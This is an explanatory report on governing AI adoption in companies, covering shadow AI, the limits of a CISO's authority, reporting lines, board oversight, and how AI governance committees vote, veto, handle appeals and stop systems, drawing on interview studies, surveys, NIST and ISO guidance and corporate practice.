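Checks at purchase and release don't catch changes that involve neither. Suppose a company reviewed and bought a document editor in 2022, and in 2026 the supplier adds an AI assistant to it at no extra charge. Procurement has no order to review, engineering has nothing to release, and the company's documents are already in the product. The security team's approval is still on file, but it was given for the editor without the assistant.

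Interviewees repeatedly told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues about vendors adding or changing AI features in their products. One said that vendors were "effectively turning [features] on", and another found mentions of AI "embedded in small text" in update notices. A third complained that suppliers "change the model whenever they want". Employees then try the new feature, and the security team learns about it late and in little detail.

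The study is mainly about shadow AI. Between December 2025 and April 2026, the researchers interviewed 32 people at 27 organisations that provide communications, energy, and water and sewerage services. All but one of the organisations reported shadow AI, and that one credited its early blocking of unapproved tools. One interviewee guessed that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used it. The researchers recruited interviewees through professional networks, and only one of the 32 worked mainly in security and risk, so the study is better evidence of how shadow AI arises than of how many people use it.

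Most of the use was ordinary office work, such as drafting reports, looking up regulations and getting help with code. People usually chose public tools because they were easy to get and saved time, while the approved alternative was late, limited or missing. Some of these operators plan their spending four or five years ahead, which makes it hard to pay for a tool that did not exist when they set the budget. Enthusiastic executives also led staff to think that experiments were welcome. The people with the most technical knowledge did not always set a good example either. One interviewee said that administrators "can install anything", and another admitted writing a technical report with an unapproved tool.

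Interviewees reported no major incidents, but they said staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and drafts for regulators to public AI tools. In one case, staff uploaded code that contained personal information, which counted as a privacy breach. One organisation's monitoring software raised more than 1,300 alerts about data in a month. Several interviewees played this down, and one called the incidents "real benign stuff". They may be right, but this is hard for an organisation to judge when it can't see what employees do on their own phones. Nobody knew of any shadow AI agents either, but senior managers might not hear about them.

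Most interviewees doubted that a CISO could solve the problem by blocking AI tools. An employee can photograph a screen and upload the picture from a personal phone, where the company "can't see it at all". Most organisations therefore preferred to monitor use, train staff and offer an approved tool. All of them did block the Chinese model DeepSeek on the Australian government's advice. Organisations could evidently block a tool on company equipment when an outside authority had already made the decision. With ChatGPT, each organisation had to weigh the risk against its staff's convenience, and many let staff keep using it.

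### Budgets, incentives and expertise

The data, legal, procurement and engineering departments all control money that the CISO does not. Learmount found that CISOs often lack formal authority over the budgets they are supposed to protect, and that being "invited" to take part in decisions is "not a vote". A CISO can use the security budget to buy monitoring software, but it won't cover the engineers' time to rebuild a connection or the revenue that sales loses when a launch is delayed. If the CISO reports to the CIO, even the security budget may depend on an executive who wants the project to go ahead.

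The benefits of an AI system go largely to the department that uses it, while the whole company pays for a leak. Suppose an AI agent would earn the sales department $200,000 a year but has a 2% yearly chance of causing a leak that costs the company $15 million. The expected loss is $300,000 a year, so on average the company is $100,000 a year worse off with the agent. But if only a tenth of the cost of a leak would come out of the sales budget, the department's expected loss is just $30,000 a year, and even a careful and honest head of sales will want to go ahead.

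Companies can make executives bear more of the loss. For the doctoral thesis *Teacher, enforcer, soothsayer, scapegoat*, Da Silva (2022) read the annual reports of 18 companies and found several that cut or reclaimed pay after failures in managing cyber risk. Such penalties narrow the gap, but executives can still easily give less weight to a small chance of losing a bonus in three years than to a sales target due this quarter.

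Executives could correct for these incentives by listening to the CISO, but they have trouble judging what the CISO tells them. *Cyber security is a dark art* (Da Silva and Jensen, 2022) draws on interviews with 15 CISOs and six senior leaders at 18 companies, mostly multinationals based in the UK, between October 2019 and July 2020. The leaders admitted that they lacked the expertise and had to trust those who had it. One CISO said this made it "very easy to mislead" a board, and made a point of being honest. A chief executive described having to judge "on the fly" whether "somebody is bullshitting or not".

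Da Silva and Jensen call the self-serving use of this advantage "cyber sophistry". A CISO who predicts increasingly sophisticated attacks becomes harder to replace and can ask for a bigger budget. An executive who suspects this has reason to discount a warning, but usually can't tell whether that warning is exaggerated. It is therefore risky either to ignore the CISO or to give the CISO the final say. Da Silva and Jensen suggest that companies appoint a second senior security expert, possibly as a non-executive, to challenge the first. They would also like leaders to treat the CISO rather like a weather forecaster, who estimates the danger and leaves others to decide whether to travel.

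A practising CISO conducted the interviews before the current wave of AI tools and recruited participants largely through professional contacts. CISOs outnumbered other leaders among the participants by more than two to one. The study is therefore better evidence of how CISOs see their own position than of how other executives see it.

### Enforcement by consent

Even when a CISO has a rule to enforce, it works only if other people go along with it. Da Silva and Jensen noticed that several CISOs described what amounts to governance by consent. One was proud of turning security from something "done to" colleagues into something "done with them". Another felt that the pandemic had made people less willing to accept controls, and a third felt that colleagues treated the security team like a body they had to negotiate with.

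One CISO in Da Silva's thesis was content to be accountable only for "raising the profile of a risk", while the repair was "a business decision". Another told the leader of one part of the business that they had no authority to accept a risk that endangered the rest. That power is useful, but it does not let the CISO make the decision instead.

Some CISOs have real authority. One CISO in the thesis had forced the company to shut down all its factories to install security updates, a far more drastic step than refusing the marketing team an AI writing assistant. The thesis does not explain what gave that CISO the power. In other companies, according to Da Silva and Jensen, leaders expected the CISO to decide on their behalf whether a risk was acceptable.

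Job insecurity discourages CISOs from using what authority they have. "If something goes wrong", one said, "you're the guy [that gets fired]". But refusing too often is also risky. CISOs told Da Silva that they were seen as "the ministry of no" and as the people who "put the no into innovation". It is sensible for a CISO in that position to oppose only a few decisions, and a cheap AI tool for the marketing department is unlikely to be one of them. In 13 of the 15 interviews, CISOs described themselves as pragmatic or used a similar word. Da Silva adds that CISOs may find new jobs fairly easily, which should make some of them bolder.

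Learmount's evidence is consistent with this and more recent. One CISO tried to insist that staff use only devices owned by the institution, and the board resisted. Some interviewees were negotiating legal protection as part of their pay. Interviewees described specific events, which makes the study more concrete than most surveys, but ISTARI sells security services and its chief executive wrote the foreword. Two quotations are also attributed differently in the study and in Cambridge Judge Business School's announcement, *Report: growing CISO role poses risks for companies* (2026). For example, the announcement credits a remark about home working to a retail CISO, while the study credits it to the chief executive of a healthcare trust. These discrepancies matter less here than the general pattern.

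In German public agencies, by contrast, the people responsible for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility can have veto rights over projects, according to interviews with six officials at six agencies reported in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025). Well-established governance generally existed only where the law required it. The sample is small, all six officials were recruited through a course on AI, and public agencies don't face competitive pressure to bring products to market quickly. Still, the vetoes show that security work need not be limited to giving advice.

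### Why other departments should keep some of these decisions

A CISO with the final say would have skewed incentives too. Suppose the same sales agent had a 0.1% yearly chance of a leak. The expected loss would fall to $15,000 a year against a gain of $200,000, so the company should use the agent. But a CISO who gets no credit for the sales and would lose their job over a leak still has a reason to reject it.

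The other departments also know things that the CISO doesn't. Gu, a CISO, rejects taking over the privacy function because privacy specialists define the company's obligations and decide what is fair to the people whose data it holds. Learmount found that organisations tended to do better when department heads owned the cyber risks in their areas, with the CISO's support, than when one central team ran everything. This finding is an impression from interviews and isn't backed by a count of incidents. This approach also depends on people knowing what they own. One interviewee's company put up posters declaring security everyone's responsibility, and at first nobody knew what to do.

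Security teams also make mistakes. In the speech that ITPro reported, Vintz described a "major financial institution" whose security team had set up an internal AI assistant and misconfigured it, letting thousands of employees retrieve financial models, strategy documents and private messages. Vintz did not name the institution, so the story is hard to check, but a security vendor would have no obvious reason to invent it.

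Security teams also have trouble governing their own use of AI. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) interviewed people who work in security operations centres, which monitor for attacks. CISOs and managers among them questioned who controlled the use of language models there. One manager feared that analysts who come to trust a model will "skip the review, because it's easier", and that the model will gradually make more of the decisions without anyone noticing. An engineer facing a launch deadline could develop the same habit.

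These are good arguments for letting a head of sales decide whether a benefit is worth a risk. They are much weaker for the $7,200 writing assistant or the feature that a supplier switches on overnight. In those cases, no business leader weighs the benefit against the risk, and the company takes the risk because nobody had to make a decision.

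## Does it matter whom the security leader reports to?

A common proposal for strengthening the CISO's position is to change whom the CISO reports to. The CISO's boss sets the CISO's pay and targets, argues for the security budget and usually hears a warning before anyone more senior does. A different boss can therefore affect how freely the CISO speaks and how far up the organisation a warning goes, but the change doesn't by itself give the CISO the right to decide on another department's purchase or release.

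### How common each reporting line is

Most CISOs still report to a technology executive. IANS and Artico Search surveyed 662 CISOs between April and November 2025 and found that 64% reported into IT and 36% to business leaders (Hildreth, 2026, *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever*). According to CSO's *It’s time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026), a trade-press article on the same survey, 11% of CISOs report to the chief executive (CEO), and 5% each to the chief financial officer (CFO), chief risk officer and legal counsel.

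The *2026 Global CISO Leadership Report* (2026) from Hitch Partners, which recruits security executives, covers more than 625 security leaders, nearly all in North America. In its breakdown, 30% of CISOs report to a chief technology officer (CTO) or head of engineering, 22% to the CIO, 16% to the CEO, and 10% each to the CFO and general counsel. Elsewhere, the report gives the share reporting to the CIO as 22% at private companies and 34% at public ones, so the breakdown probably describes private companies only.

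Whom a CISO reports to varies greatly with company size. In Hitch's survey, 32% of CISOs at companies with fewer than 500 employees report to the CEO, against 3% at companies with more than 10,000. The share reporting to the CIO rises from 7% to 47%. Sweeney writes in *Majority of CISOs now hold executive level titles IANS reports* that CISOs with executive-level titles are twice as likely as those at vice-president level to report to a business leader. If CISOs who report outside IT seem to do better, the reason may be their rank or the size of their company.

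Splunk has published far higher figures for the share of security leaders who report to the CEO, with 84% in healthcare and 34% in financial services, a sector it described as lagging. The gap is too wide to be due to chance. Splunk's respondents may have worked at different kinds of company, or some may have counted regular briefings as reporting.

CISOs in newly created posts tend to report higher up than those who fill existing ones. Karanja and Rosso (2017), in *The Chief Information Security Officer*, identified 55 companies that hired a CISO between 2010 and 2014 and announced it in a press release, then used company reports and organisation charts to check whom each CISO reported to. In 27 cases (49%) it was the CEO, and in 16 (29%) the CIO. Among CISOs who reported to one of these two, 20 of the 26 in newly created posts reported to the CEO, compared with 6 of the 16 in existing posts.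 A difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

Karanja and Rosso suggest that a company can more easily create a new post near the top than change whom an existing one reports to. Their sample favours companies that wanted to publicise the appointment, and some, such as the retailers Target and Neiman Marcus, had just suffered a breach. They left it to later research to determine whether the new CISOs improved security.

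### What each boss can offer

The table lists the usual advantages and conflicts. A second reporting line to the board, often called a dotted line, supplements the CISO's main reporting line.

| Reporting line | Decisions it brings within reach | Conflict it removes | Conflict it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIO | IT projects, system access, the IT budget | Rivalry between IT and security over money and priorities | The CISO has to report flaws in the boss's own systems |
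| CEO | Disputes between departments, company priorities | The CIO can no longer hold back bad news about IT | The CISO's boss also answers for growth, and has little time |
| Chief risk officer | Risk appetite, rules for risk acceptance | The people who judge a system no longer work for those who run it | The risk department may have to check security controls that its own staff operate |
| General counsel | Contract terms, privacy advice, public disclosures | Security no longer depends on IT's delivery targets | A lawyer worried about lawsuits may discourage written warnings |
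| Second line to the board | The security budget, risk appetite, pressure on executives | The CISO's boss can no longer filter every warning | The CISO may have to contradict the person who sets their pay |

The best-known conflict arises when the CISO reports to the CIO. Karanja and Rosso warn that a CISO may be reluctant to reveal flaws that make the CIO look bad. The CIO's authority can also be too narrow. Fortune (2024) describes the tension when a CISO tries to set rules for all of a company's technology but reports to a CIO who oversees only the IT that employees use.

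But working for the CIO has practical advantages. IT departments are used to running large budgets and have project managers to spare, as IANS's *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025) points out, while a CISO who moves to the legal department may have to build that capacity from scratch. At mid-size companies, the CIO is also most often accountable for AI governance, as Hinton reported, so a CISO who works for the CIO has regular access to the person who makes decisions about AI. The drawback is that the CIO may also have promised the board an AI project by a set date.

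Reporting to the CTO, which IANS counts as reporting within IT, puts the CISO closest to software releases. The CTO can hold back a product that the CISO considers unsafe, but also has to explain the delay.

Banks have particular reasons to have the CISO report to the chief risk officer. The consultancy Protiviti (2021) traces a change in banks' reporting structures to 2014 guidelines from a US bank regulator, which were based on the three lines of defence. A CISO in the risk department can help write the rules on who may accept which risks. For AI, that could matter more than winning any single argument, because the rules would also apply to projects the CISO never hears about. The drawback is that the CISO is further from the engineers who make the small technical choices.

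SC Media describes a company whose board rejected several of these options and had the security chief report to the chief marketing officer, whom the directors regarded as an agent of change. They thought the CIO had a conflict of interest, feared that a CFO would make the security chief constantly defend spending, and doubted that the chief counsel's department could move fast enough. SC Media considered the choice atypical and noted that marketing departments are rarely equipped to handle large operational or legal problems. The decision makes more sense as a judgement about one capable executive than as a model for other companies.

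### Why a senior boss may not stop a contract

Giving the CISO a new boss doesn't change who can commit a company to a contract or put a product in front of customers. The company's signing rules and release process determine that. If the CISO of the office-equipment company starts reporting to the CEO instead of the CIO, the CISO becomes the head of sales's equal but gains no authority over them. To stop the AI agent, the CISO still has to persuade the head of sales or ask the CEO to overrule them.

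Such appeals use up the CEO's time and goodwill. Suppose the security team objects to 40 purchases and releases a year and the CEO is willing to settle ten of them. Whoever has the sign-off decides the other 30. The $7,200 writing assistant from the previous section wouldn't be among the 40, since nobody asked security about it.

Moving out from under the CIO might also make it harder for the CISO to get IT work delayed. A CISO who reported to the CIO could ask their boss to delay the agent's connection to the customer database, because IT had to build it. After the move, the CISO has to ask a former boss who has their own schedule to meet.

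A senior reporting line can still help indirectly. If the CEO sides with the CISO in one or two well-known disputes, department heads may start to settle earlier, and the CISO gains influence without any change in the rules. But that influence depends on the CEO and could disappear with the next one. IANS's own advice assumes that business leadership, not IT or security, decides whether to accept, reduce or transfer a risk, so the CISO would not have the final say under any boss.

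### The claim that leaving the CIO cuts losses

In June 2014, a few months after thieves stole the details of more than 40 million payment cards from Target, the retailer hired a CISO who would report to its CIO. Two commentators in a newsletter from SANS, a security training organisation, thought this reporting line would weaken the CISO. A third, John Pescatore, saw "zero real-world correlation" between that reporting line and the quality of security.

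CSO's *Maybe it really does matter who the CISO reports to* (2014) responded to Pescatore with results from a survey of more than 9,000 respondents by the consultancy PwC and the magazines CSO and CIO. Organisations whose CISO reported to the CIO had 14% more downtime from security incidents and 46% higher financial losses than those whose CISO reported to the CEO. The previous year's survey had found differences in the same direction.

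Pescatore was wrong if he meant that nobody had found a correlation. But the article mentions no adjustment for company size, which could produce the correlation by itself. Suppose that a small company loses $100,000 a year to security incidents and a large one loses $1 million, regardless of whom the CISO reports to. If there were equal numbers of each, with reporting lines in the proportions Hitch gives for its smallest and largest companies, about 91% of the CISOs under a CEO would work at small companies and 87% of those under a CIO at large ones. Average losses would be about $177,000 under a CEO and $883,000 under a CIO, a fivefold difference due entirely to company size. A much weaker size effect would be enough to explain the 46%.

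The closest test of the reporting line is Gao's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, which uses operating income as its outcome. It compared companies whose CISOs reported to the head of IT with those whose CISOs reported to someone else. Companies with greater security awareness tended to have lower operating income, but the link was weaker where the CISO reported outside IT. This gives some support to moving the CISO out of IT, since attention to security seems to cost such companies less, but it doesn't show that they suffer fewer breaches.

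### Executives' expertise and the trouble with counting breaches

Research on breaches has looked more at the executives above the CISO than at whom the CISO reports to. In *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, Haislip, Lim and Pinsker (2017) studied companies in the S&P 1500, a stock index of large, medium-sized and small American companies, from 2005 to 2013. They counted executives as IT experts if they had a degree in a field such as computer science or had held an IT job. Their data cover 9,633 firm-years (one company in one year) and 127 reported breaches. The breach counts for each group in the table are calculated from their published percentages.

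| Group | Firm-years | Reported breaches | Share with a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO with IT expertise | 676 | 12 | 1.8% |
| CFO with IT expertise | 554 | 4 | 0.7% |
| Board technology committee | 230 | 5 | 2.2% |
| All companies | 9,633 | 127 | 1.3% |

After adjusting for company size, debt and other differences, Haislip and colleagues found that the odds of a reported breach were about 1.7 times as high with an expert CEO, 2.9 times as high with a technology committee, and less than half as high with an expert CFO. The CEO and CFO results were only weakly significant, which is unsurprising with 12 breaches in one group and four in the other. Companies with both a committee and an expert CEO or CFO reported no breaches, but the average rate would predict only about half a breach in the roughly 40 firm-years covered.

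Haislip and colleagues attributed the higher number of reported breaches under expert CEOs to better detection and reporting, and the lower number under expert CFOs to better prevention. They had predicted and explained both results, but the opposite results would have been just as easy to explain. They also acknowledged that companies with expert CEOs or technology committees might actually suffer more breaches.

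Their later version, *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, extends the period to 2017 and reverses the CEO result, so that a CEO's IT expertise is now associated with fewer breaches. The direction of the CFO result is unchanged. Having a CIO on the top management team, which made almost no difference in the early version, is now associated with fewer breaches of every type examined. The four extra years may have given a more accurate picture, or changes in the analysis may explain the differences.

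Reported breaches are an ambiguous measure of security because a breach is counted only if attackers get in, the company notices and the company discloses it. Suppose a company suffers ten breaches, notices five and discloses all five. A new executive then improves prevention and detection, so that the company suffers eight breaches, notices six and discloses all six. Security has improved, but reported breaches have risen by a fifth. Another company could cut its reported breaches to zero by switching off its monitoring, without preventing any.

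Disclosure also depends on incentives, so breach counts partly reflect who gains from disclosing. In another part of the dissertation, Gao studied public companies that had suffered breaches and found that higher pay for technology executives went with faster notices to the SEC, while higher pay for other executives went with slower ones. Cybersecurity experience on the board weakened the first association and strengthened the second.

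None of these studies examined whom the CISO reported to. Still, the later result for CIOs casts some doubt on the view that the CIO is mainly a threat to good security. A CIO who is one of the top executives may be a more useful boss for a CISO than one who isn't, and surveys that treat all CIOs alike would miss this difference.

### A place on the top management team

Some companies go further and put the CISO on the top management team, the small group of executives who run the company. *Chief Information Security Officers on Top Management Teams*, a study that followed S&P 1500 companies over time, links this to more innovation. The proposed reasons are lower security risk, stronger security controls, and easier adoption of new technology that carries its own security risks.

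The third reason is the most relevant to AI. A CISO who joins early discussions can suggest a safe way to use a tool before anyone signs a contract. For example, they might suggest an agent that drafts emails but can't send them. This would also help CISOs who have a reputation among colleagues for saying no.

The result doesn't show that a CISO on the top team could have refused the tool, or that these companies had fewer breaches. Companies also don't make such appointments at random. In an earlier version of the study, in Gao's dissertation, companies were more likely to put a CISO on the top team if others in their industry had done so or had suffered data breaches. If such appointments are more common in industries that attackers often hit, a simple comparison of breach numbers could make top-team CISOs look less effective than they are.

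The CISO's experience matters as well as their position. Gao found a stronger effect on innovation when the CISO had worked in the same industry before. Experience in other industries helped only when the company's own industry was fairly stable.

### What access to the board changes

At public companies, 63% of CISOs already report to the board quarterly, compared with 39% at private ones, according to Hitch. Hunt Scanlon's *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* cites a finding by IANS and Artico that such dotted lines are often at least as important as the direct reporting line. Their value to a CISO depends on what boards do with the information.

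Boards at some of the largest UK-based companies mostly approve security budgets. Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse (2025), in *Where Are We On Cyber?*, interviewed 18 people in the first half of 2021: six executives, four non-executive directors, five CISOs and three consultants. Most said that setting the right budget was the only security decision boards took part in. One CISO had to explain to the board that they needed less money from it and more challenging questions.

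Directors often avoided those questions for fear of looking ignorant about technology. This gives CISOs, and the executives they report to, considerable influence over what the board hears. Opdenbusch and colleagues even describe the CISOs as the ones in power. That is a fair description of their conversations with the board, but this influence doesn't give CISOs control over other departments' decisions, such as the contracts the sales department signs.

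Most of the CISOs in these organisations reported mainly to the CIO, and more often spoke to a risk or audit committee than to the full board. One CISO never presented in person and thought it worked "really well" to have the CFO do it, because the CFO could put the risks in business terms. Another cared less about the reporting line than about "the access that I have got to make things happen". The interviews predate the current wave of AI tools. The researchers found their first participants through contacts at a programme linked to Britain's cybersecurity agency, so these boards may take more interest in security than most.

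The same kind of access to the board can vary a lot between universities. *A Contingency View of CISO–Board Interactions in Information Security Governance* (Nodehi, Huygh and colleagues, 2025) draws on a workshop with all 12 CISOs of one country's public universities. Some said their boards took an interest only after something had gone wrong. One described an emergency meeting after an attack, at which "suddenly, there was money available". Others made sure they had regular contact, and one of them would turn up uninvited if necessary.

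In the clearest case of access leading to action, a board member helped a CISO present multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) as an urgent requirement before Christmas. The board member's authority backed the CISO's argument. Only CISOs took part in the workshop, and universities are more decentralised than most companies. Even so, a CISO who wanted every department to register its AI tools would probably need the same kind of help.

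AlbanyCEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) covers a benchmark report which concluded that good oversight depends less on how often CISOs report than on the depth of the discussion and on clear decision rights. Opdenbusch and colleagues would like boards to decide concrete matters, such as which countries and partner organisations may hold the company's data, or how long an outage the company can tolerate. A board could do the same for AI, for instance by ruling that no AI agent may contact customers without a person's approval. The head of sales would then have to follow that rule whether the CISO reported to the CEO or to the CIO.

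## How does a cross-functional AI governance committee decide, and when is it binding?

A board can set a few firm rules for AI, but it meets too rarely to apply them to every new project. Companies often give that work to an AI governance committee, a standing group from several departments that reviews proposed uses of AI. Some committees can only advise, while others can stop a project unless someone more senior overrules them. It can be hard to tell which kind a company has, because both hold meetings, collect forms and issue principles.

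### Who creates the committee and who sits on it

A committee can't have more authority than whoever set it up. If the CIO creates it, it can bind the IT department, but the head of sales may treat its refusals as another department's opinion. To stop a sales project, a purchase or a software release, the committee needs a charter (its written terms of reference) from the chief executive or the board. Most private companies can choose whether to have such a committee, but federal policy requires large US government agencies to have one.

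*Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, a 2026 briefing by van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, describes in detail how these committees work at one company. The briefing is from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR), which its member companies fund. In 2025 the three researchers interviewed 17 leaders at a global financial services company they call FinCo. Employees there began using unapproved AI tools soon after generative AI took off in late 2022. Worried executives responded with principles, a company-wide policy and AI Review Committees, which brought several departments together and had formal decision rights.

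The usual members come from the departments that already make the decisions behind AI risk. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), based on a review of 205 academic and 69 other sources, includes managers for legal, compliance, privacy, security, risk and sustainability among the people who set up governance in an organisation. A company that filled its committee from this list alone would have nobody to argue for a project's benefits. FinCo had roughly this problem, because members who focused on risk consistently outnumbered those who argued for new opportunities.

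The office-equipment company from the earlier example might choose seven members, one each from security, legal, data, engineering, procurement, finance and sales. Each should be senior enough to make commitments on behalf of their department. If the legal department sends a junior lawyer who has to check every answer with a superior, a committee that meets monthly may need two months to reach a decision. The head of sales should also step aside when the committee votes on the sales department's AI agent.

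### What teams submit and how the committee sorts it

A committee can only decide on projects it hears about, so the charter has to list what triggers a review. Price is a poor trigger, as the $7,200 writing assistant showed. Better triggers are the data a system reads, the actions it can take and the people it affects. IBM's (2024) report on the first five years of its AI Ethics Board describes an assessment that covers the type of data used to develop the technology, who will use it and where, and whether unintended secondary uses could cause harm.

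For the sales agent, a two-page submission would probably be enough. The committee needs to know who owns the project, which customer records the agent reads, what it can do without approval, who supplies it, who will monitor it and how to switch it off. The charter should require a new submission when any of these answers changes, including when a supplier adds AI features to an approved product.

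How much attention each case gets then depends on how it is sorted. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe a highly regulated organisation, other than FinCo, that uses three risk tiers. High-risk projects go to the full committee. Medium-risk projects can proceed on self-service platforms with built-in controls, and teams with low-risk projects go ahead on their own with approved tools. Reviewers assign the tier from a simple form, without a meeting, and later check whether the project's risk has grown.

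The person filling in a project's risk form usually wants a low rating. "Is this project high-risk?" is easy to answer too hopefully, while a factual question such as "Can the system send messages outside the company?" is harder to fudge. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, its employees answer a small set of fact-based questions, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply. Microsoft also added quality checks on the results, which seems wise because a wrong answer can let a project bypass the committee.

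### Votes, vetoes and ties

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier examined how AI companies could set up ethics boards. They identify five main design choices, one of which is how the board makes decisions and whether those decisions are binding.

Giving every committee member a veto stops more dangerous projects than majority voting does, but it also blocks more sound ones. If each of five members independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a sound project, the project passes 59% of the time when a single objection blocks it and 99% of the time when a majority decides. If each member has a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous project as dangerous, it passes 1% of the time when every member has a veto and 32% of the time under majority voting. Real members influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but the trade-off would remain.

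Limiting each veto to its holder's subject is a reasonable compromise. The CISO could block an agent whose access to the customer database breaks the security standards, and the head of legal could block an unlawful use of personal data. The CISO is more likely than the head of procurement to spot an unsafe connection, so giving their votes equal weight on that question would waste the CISO's expertise. A majority would decide everything else, including whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Veto holders should have to write down their reasons and what change would satisfy them.

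It is easier to agree on a rule for ties before one occurs. An odd number of voters prevents most ties, though absences and recusals can still cause them. Many committees give the chair a casting vote, but a chair who is an executive and has promised the board rapid AI adoption will tend to use it in favour of projects. The simplest alternative is to treat a tie as a refusal, because the sponsor has failed to win approval.

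Committees miss deadlines more often than they have tied votes. The charter could let a project go ahead if the committee hasn't responded within ten working days, which gives the committee only a veto. If the charter instead treats silence as refusal, the project needs the committee's approval. A company can sensibly use the first rule for low-risk projects and the second for high-risk ones.

### Urgent cases and appeals

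Some approvals can't wait for the next committee meeting. For these, the charter might let the CISO and the head of legal jointly approve a project for 30 days, within set limits. The approval would then expire unless the full committee renewed it. Without an end date, teams would soon find urgent approval the easiest way to get a project through.

Emergency stops need a faster rule. If the sales agent starts sending customer lists to strangers at two in the morning, one named person must be able to switch it off without a vote. The committee can review the decision within a few days, but until then the agent should stay off, and the sales department should not be able to restart it.

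Appeals should go to someone with authority over both the sponsor and the committee's members, normally the chief executive or a small group of top executives. IBM's Policy Advisory Committee could play this role. IBM describes it as a group of senior global leaders who oversee the ethics board and help set the company's risk tolerance.

An appeal weakens the committee more if the project continues in the meantime, because the refusal then has no immediate effect. It also does more damage if the chief executive can reverse the decision with a quick phone call, because sponsors will then appeal routinely. A chief executive who has to sign a risk acceptance, and so becomes the risk owner, is likely to read the file before deciding.

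### Which charter clauses make a refusal binding

The table compares two possible charters. The wording is illustrative.

| Matter | Advisory committee | Binding committee |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Teams may ask for a review | Teams must submit any project that meets a listed trigger |
| **Refusal** | The sponsor considers the committee's opinion | **The sponsor may not buy, connect or release the system** |
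| No answer by the deadline | The project goes ahead | High-risk projects wait |
| Conditions | The team considers them | The system stays offline until a named person confirms that the team has met them |
| **Appeal** | None needed, since the sponsor decides | **The chief executive decides and signs for the risk, and the project waits** |
| Emergency | The committee asks the owner to switch the system off | A named person may switch it off, and only the committee may allow a restart |
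| Later changes | The first review stands | New data, new powers or a new model require a new review |

The most important clause in the committee's charter is the one that sets out what happens when it refuses a proposal. Suppose the committee votes against letting the sales agent send emails unsupervised. The head of sales can launch it anyway if the charter is advisory, but if it is binding, they must appeal or return with a safer proposal, such as an agent that only drafts emails. The people who pay invoices and release software must also learn of the refusal, and they need purchasing and technical gates to enforce it.

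A binding charter gives authority to the committee, not to the CISO. As one of seven voters without a veto, the CISO can lose six to one and then have to defend an AI agent that the others approved. Having a vote is still better than learning about the agent after launch, and the CISO would need only three allies to stop it.

### Few boards have written AI into a charter

Company boards have their own committees and charters, which people sometimes confuse with those of management committees. The National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership organisation that sells research and training to directors, asked respondents to its *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) which of 13 listed activities their boards had performed. Of 146 respondents, 27% said their boards had written AI oversight into committee charters, and 62% said their boards had set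 aside time for the full board to discuss AI.

At least 35% of these boards had therefore discussed AI without giving any committee a written duty to oversee it. 23% had audited where their company was using AI, and 6% had set up a technology committee to oversee it. Among 65 respondents from private companies, NACD found that 18% had put AI into committee charters. That is only 12 people, so the gap between public and private companies could be due to chance.

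The 27% figure, which commentators sometimes cite to show that AI governance committees lack authority, comes from a question about board committees, such as the audit committee. A company could answer no while its managers ran a strict approval committee. It could also answer yes and have no such committee, because a board committee's duty to oversee AI usually means receiving reports and questioning executives, with no power over individual projects.

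The largest American companies seem to be somewhat ahead, although the measure is different. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026) reviewed what S&P 100 companies told shareholders in their 2025 proxy statements. It found that 54% disclosed board-level oversight of AI, and 63% of those, or about a third of the S&P 100, had assigned it to a particular committee, most commonly audit or technology. Boards with a committee dedicated to AI ethics are rarer still, as the IANS figures showed.

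### What NIST and ISO leave open

Companies that want outside guidance on authority usually turn to two documents, but neither settles whether a committee's refusal is binding. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary guidance, separate from the framework under which federal officials authorise computer systems. Its Govern function calls for companies to document roles and lines of communication for AI risk and make them clear to staff. It also calls for executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and for a diverse team to inform those decisions.

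Informing a decision means advising on it, so a company could follow this guidance with a purely advisory committee. NIST also says the relevant teams should be empowered, but doesn't list their powers. The framework's Manage function comes closer to a gate, because it calls for a decision on whether development or deployment should proceed and for someone to be responsible for switching off a system that misbehaves. The company still has to choose who makes that decision and what happens if a department ignores it.

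ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets it. Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities for the relevant roles and tell the organisation about them. It specifies only two duties that someone must have the authority to perform: ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard, and reporting to top management on how well the system works. Neither duty includes the power to refuse an AI project.

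The standard also requires designated managers to approve the plan for treating AI risks and to accept whatever risk remains. This is a real decision right, but the company chooses who holds it. It could designate the head of sales for sales projects and give the CISO no formal role. Clause 5.3 does not require a committee or rules on vetoes or appeals. A customer who wants to know whether a certified supplier can stop an unsafe release should therefore ask for the committee's charter as well as the certificate.

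Neither document prescribes a voting rule, which is understandable because both have to suit a ten-person firm as well as a global bank. But a company can meet them on paper without settling the hardest question, which is how its committee decides.

### Can Microsoft's and IBM's bodies stop a deployment?

Microsoft separates general oversight from decisions on individual cases. Its Responsible AI Council, led by President Brad Smith and Chief Technology Officer Kevin Scott, includes senior executives from every part of the business and holds quarterly oversight meetings. The Office of Responsible AI, a specialist department, works with product teams on sensitive cases. From July 2025 to June 2026, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for expert guidance, which would have averaged about 625 per meeting if the Council had judged them all.

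Microsoft conducts a closer review, called a Sensitive Use review, of a smaller group of cases that could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. It carried out more than 450 of these reviews in the same period, and more than 30% involved AI agents or similar systems.

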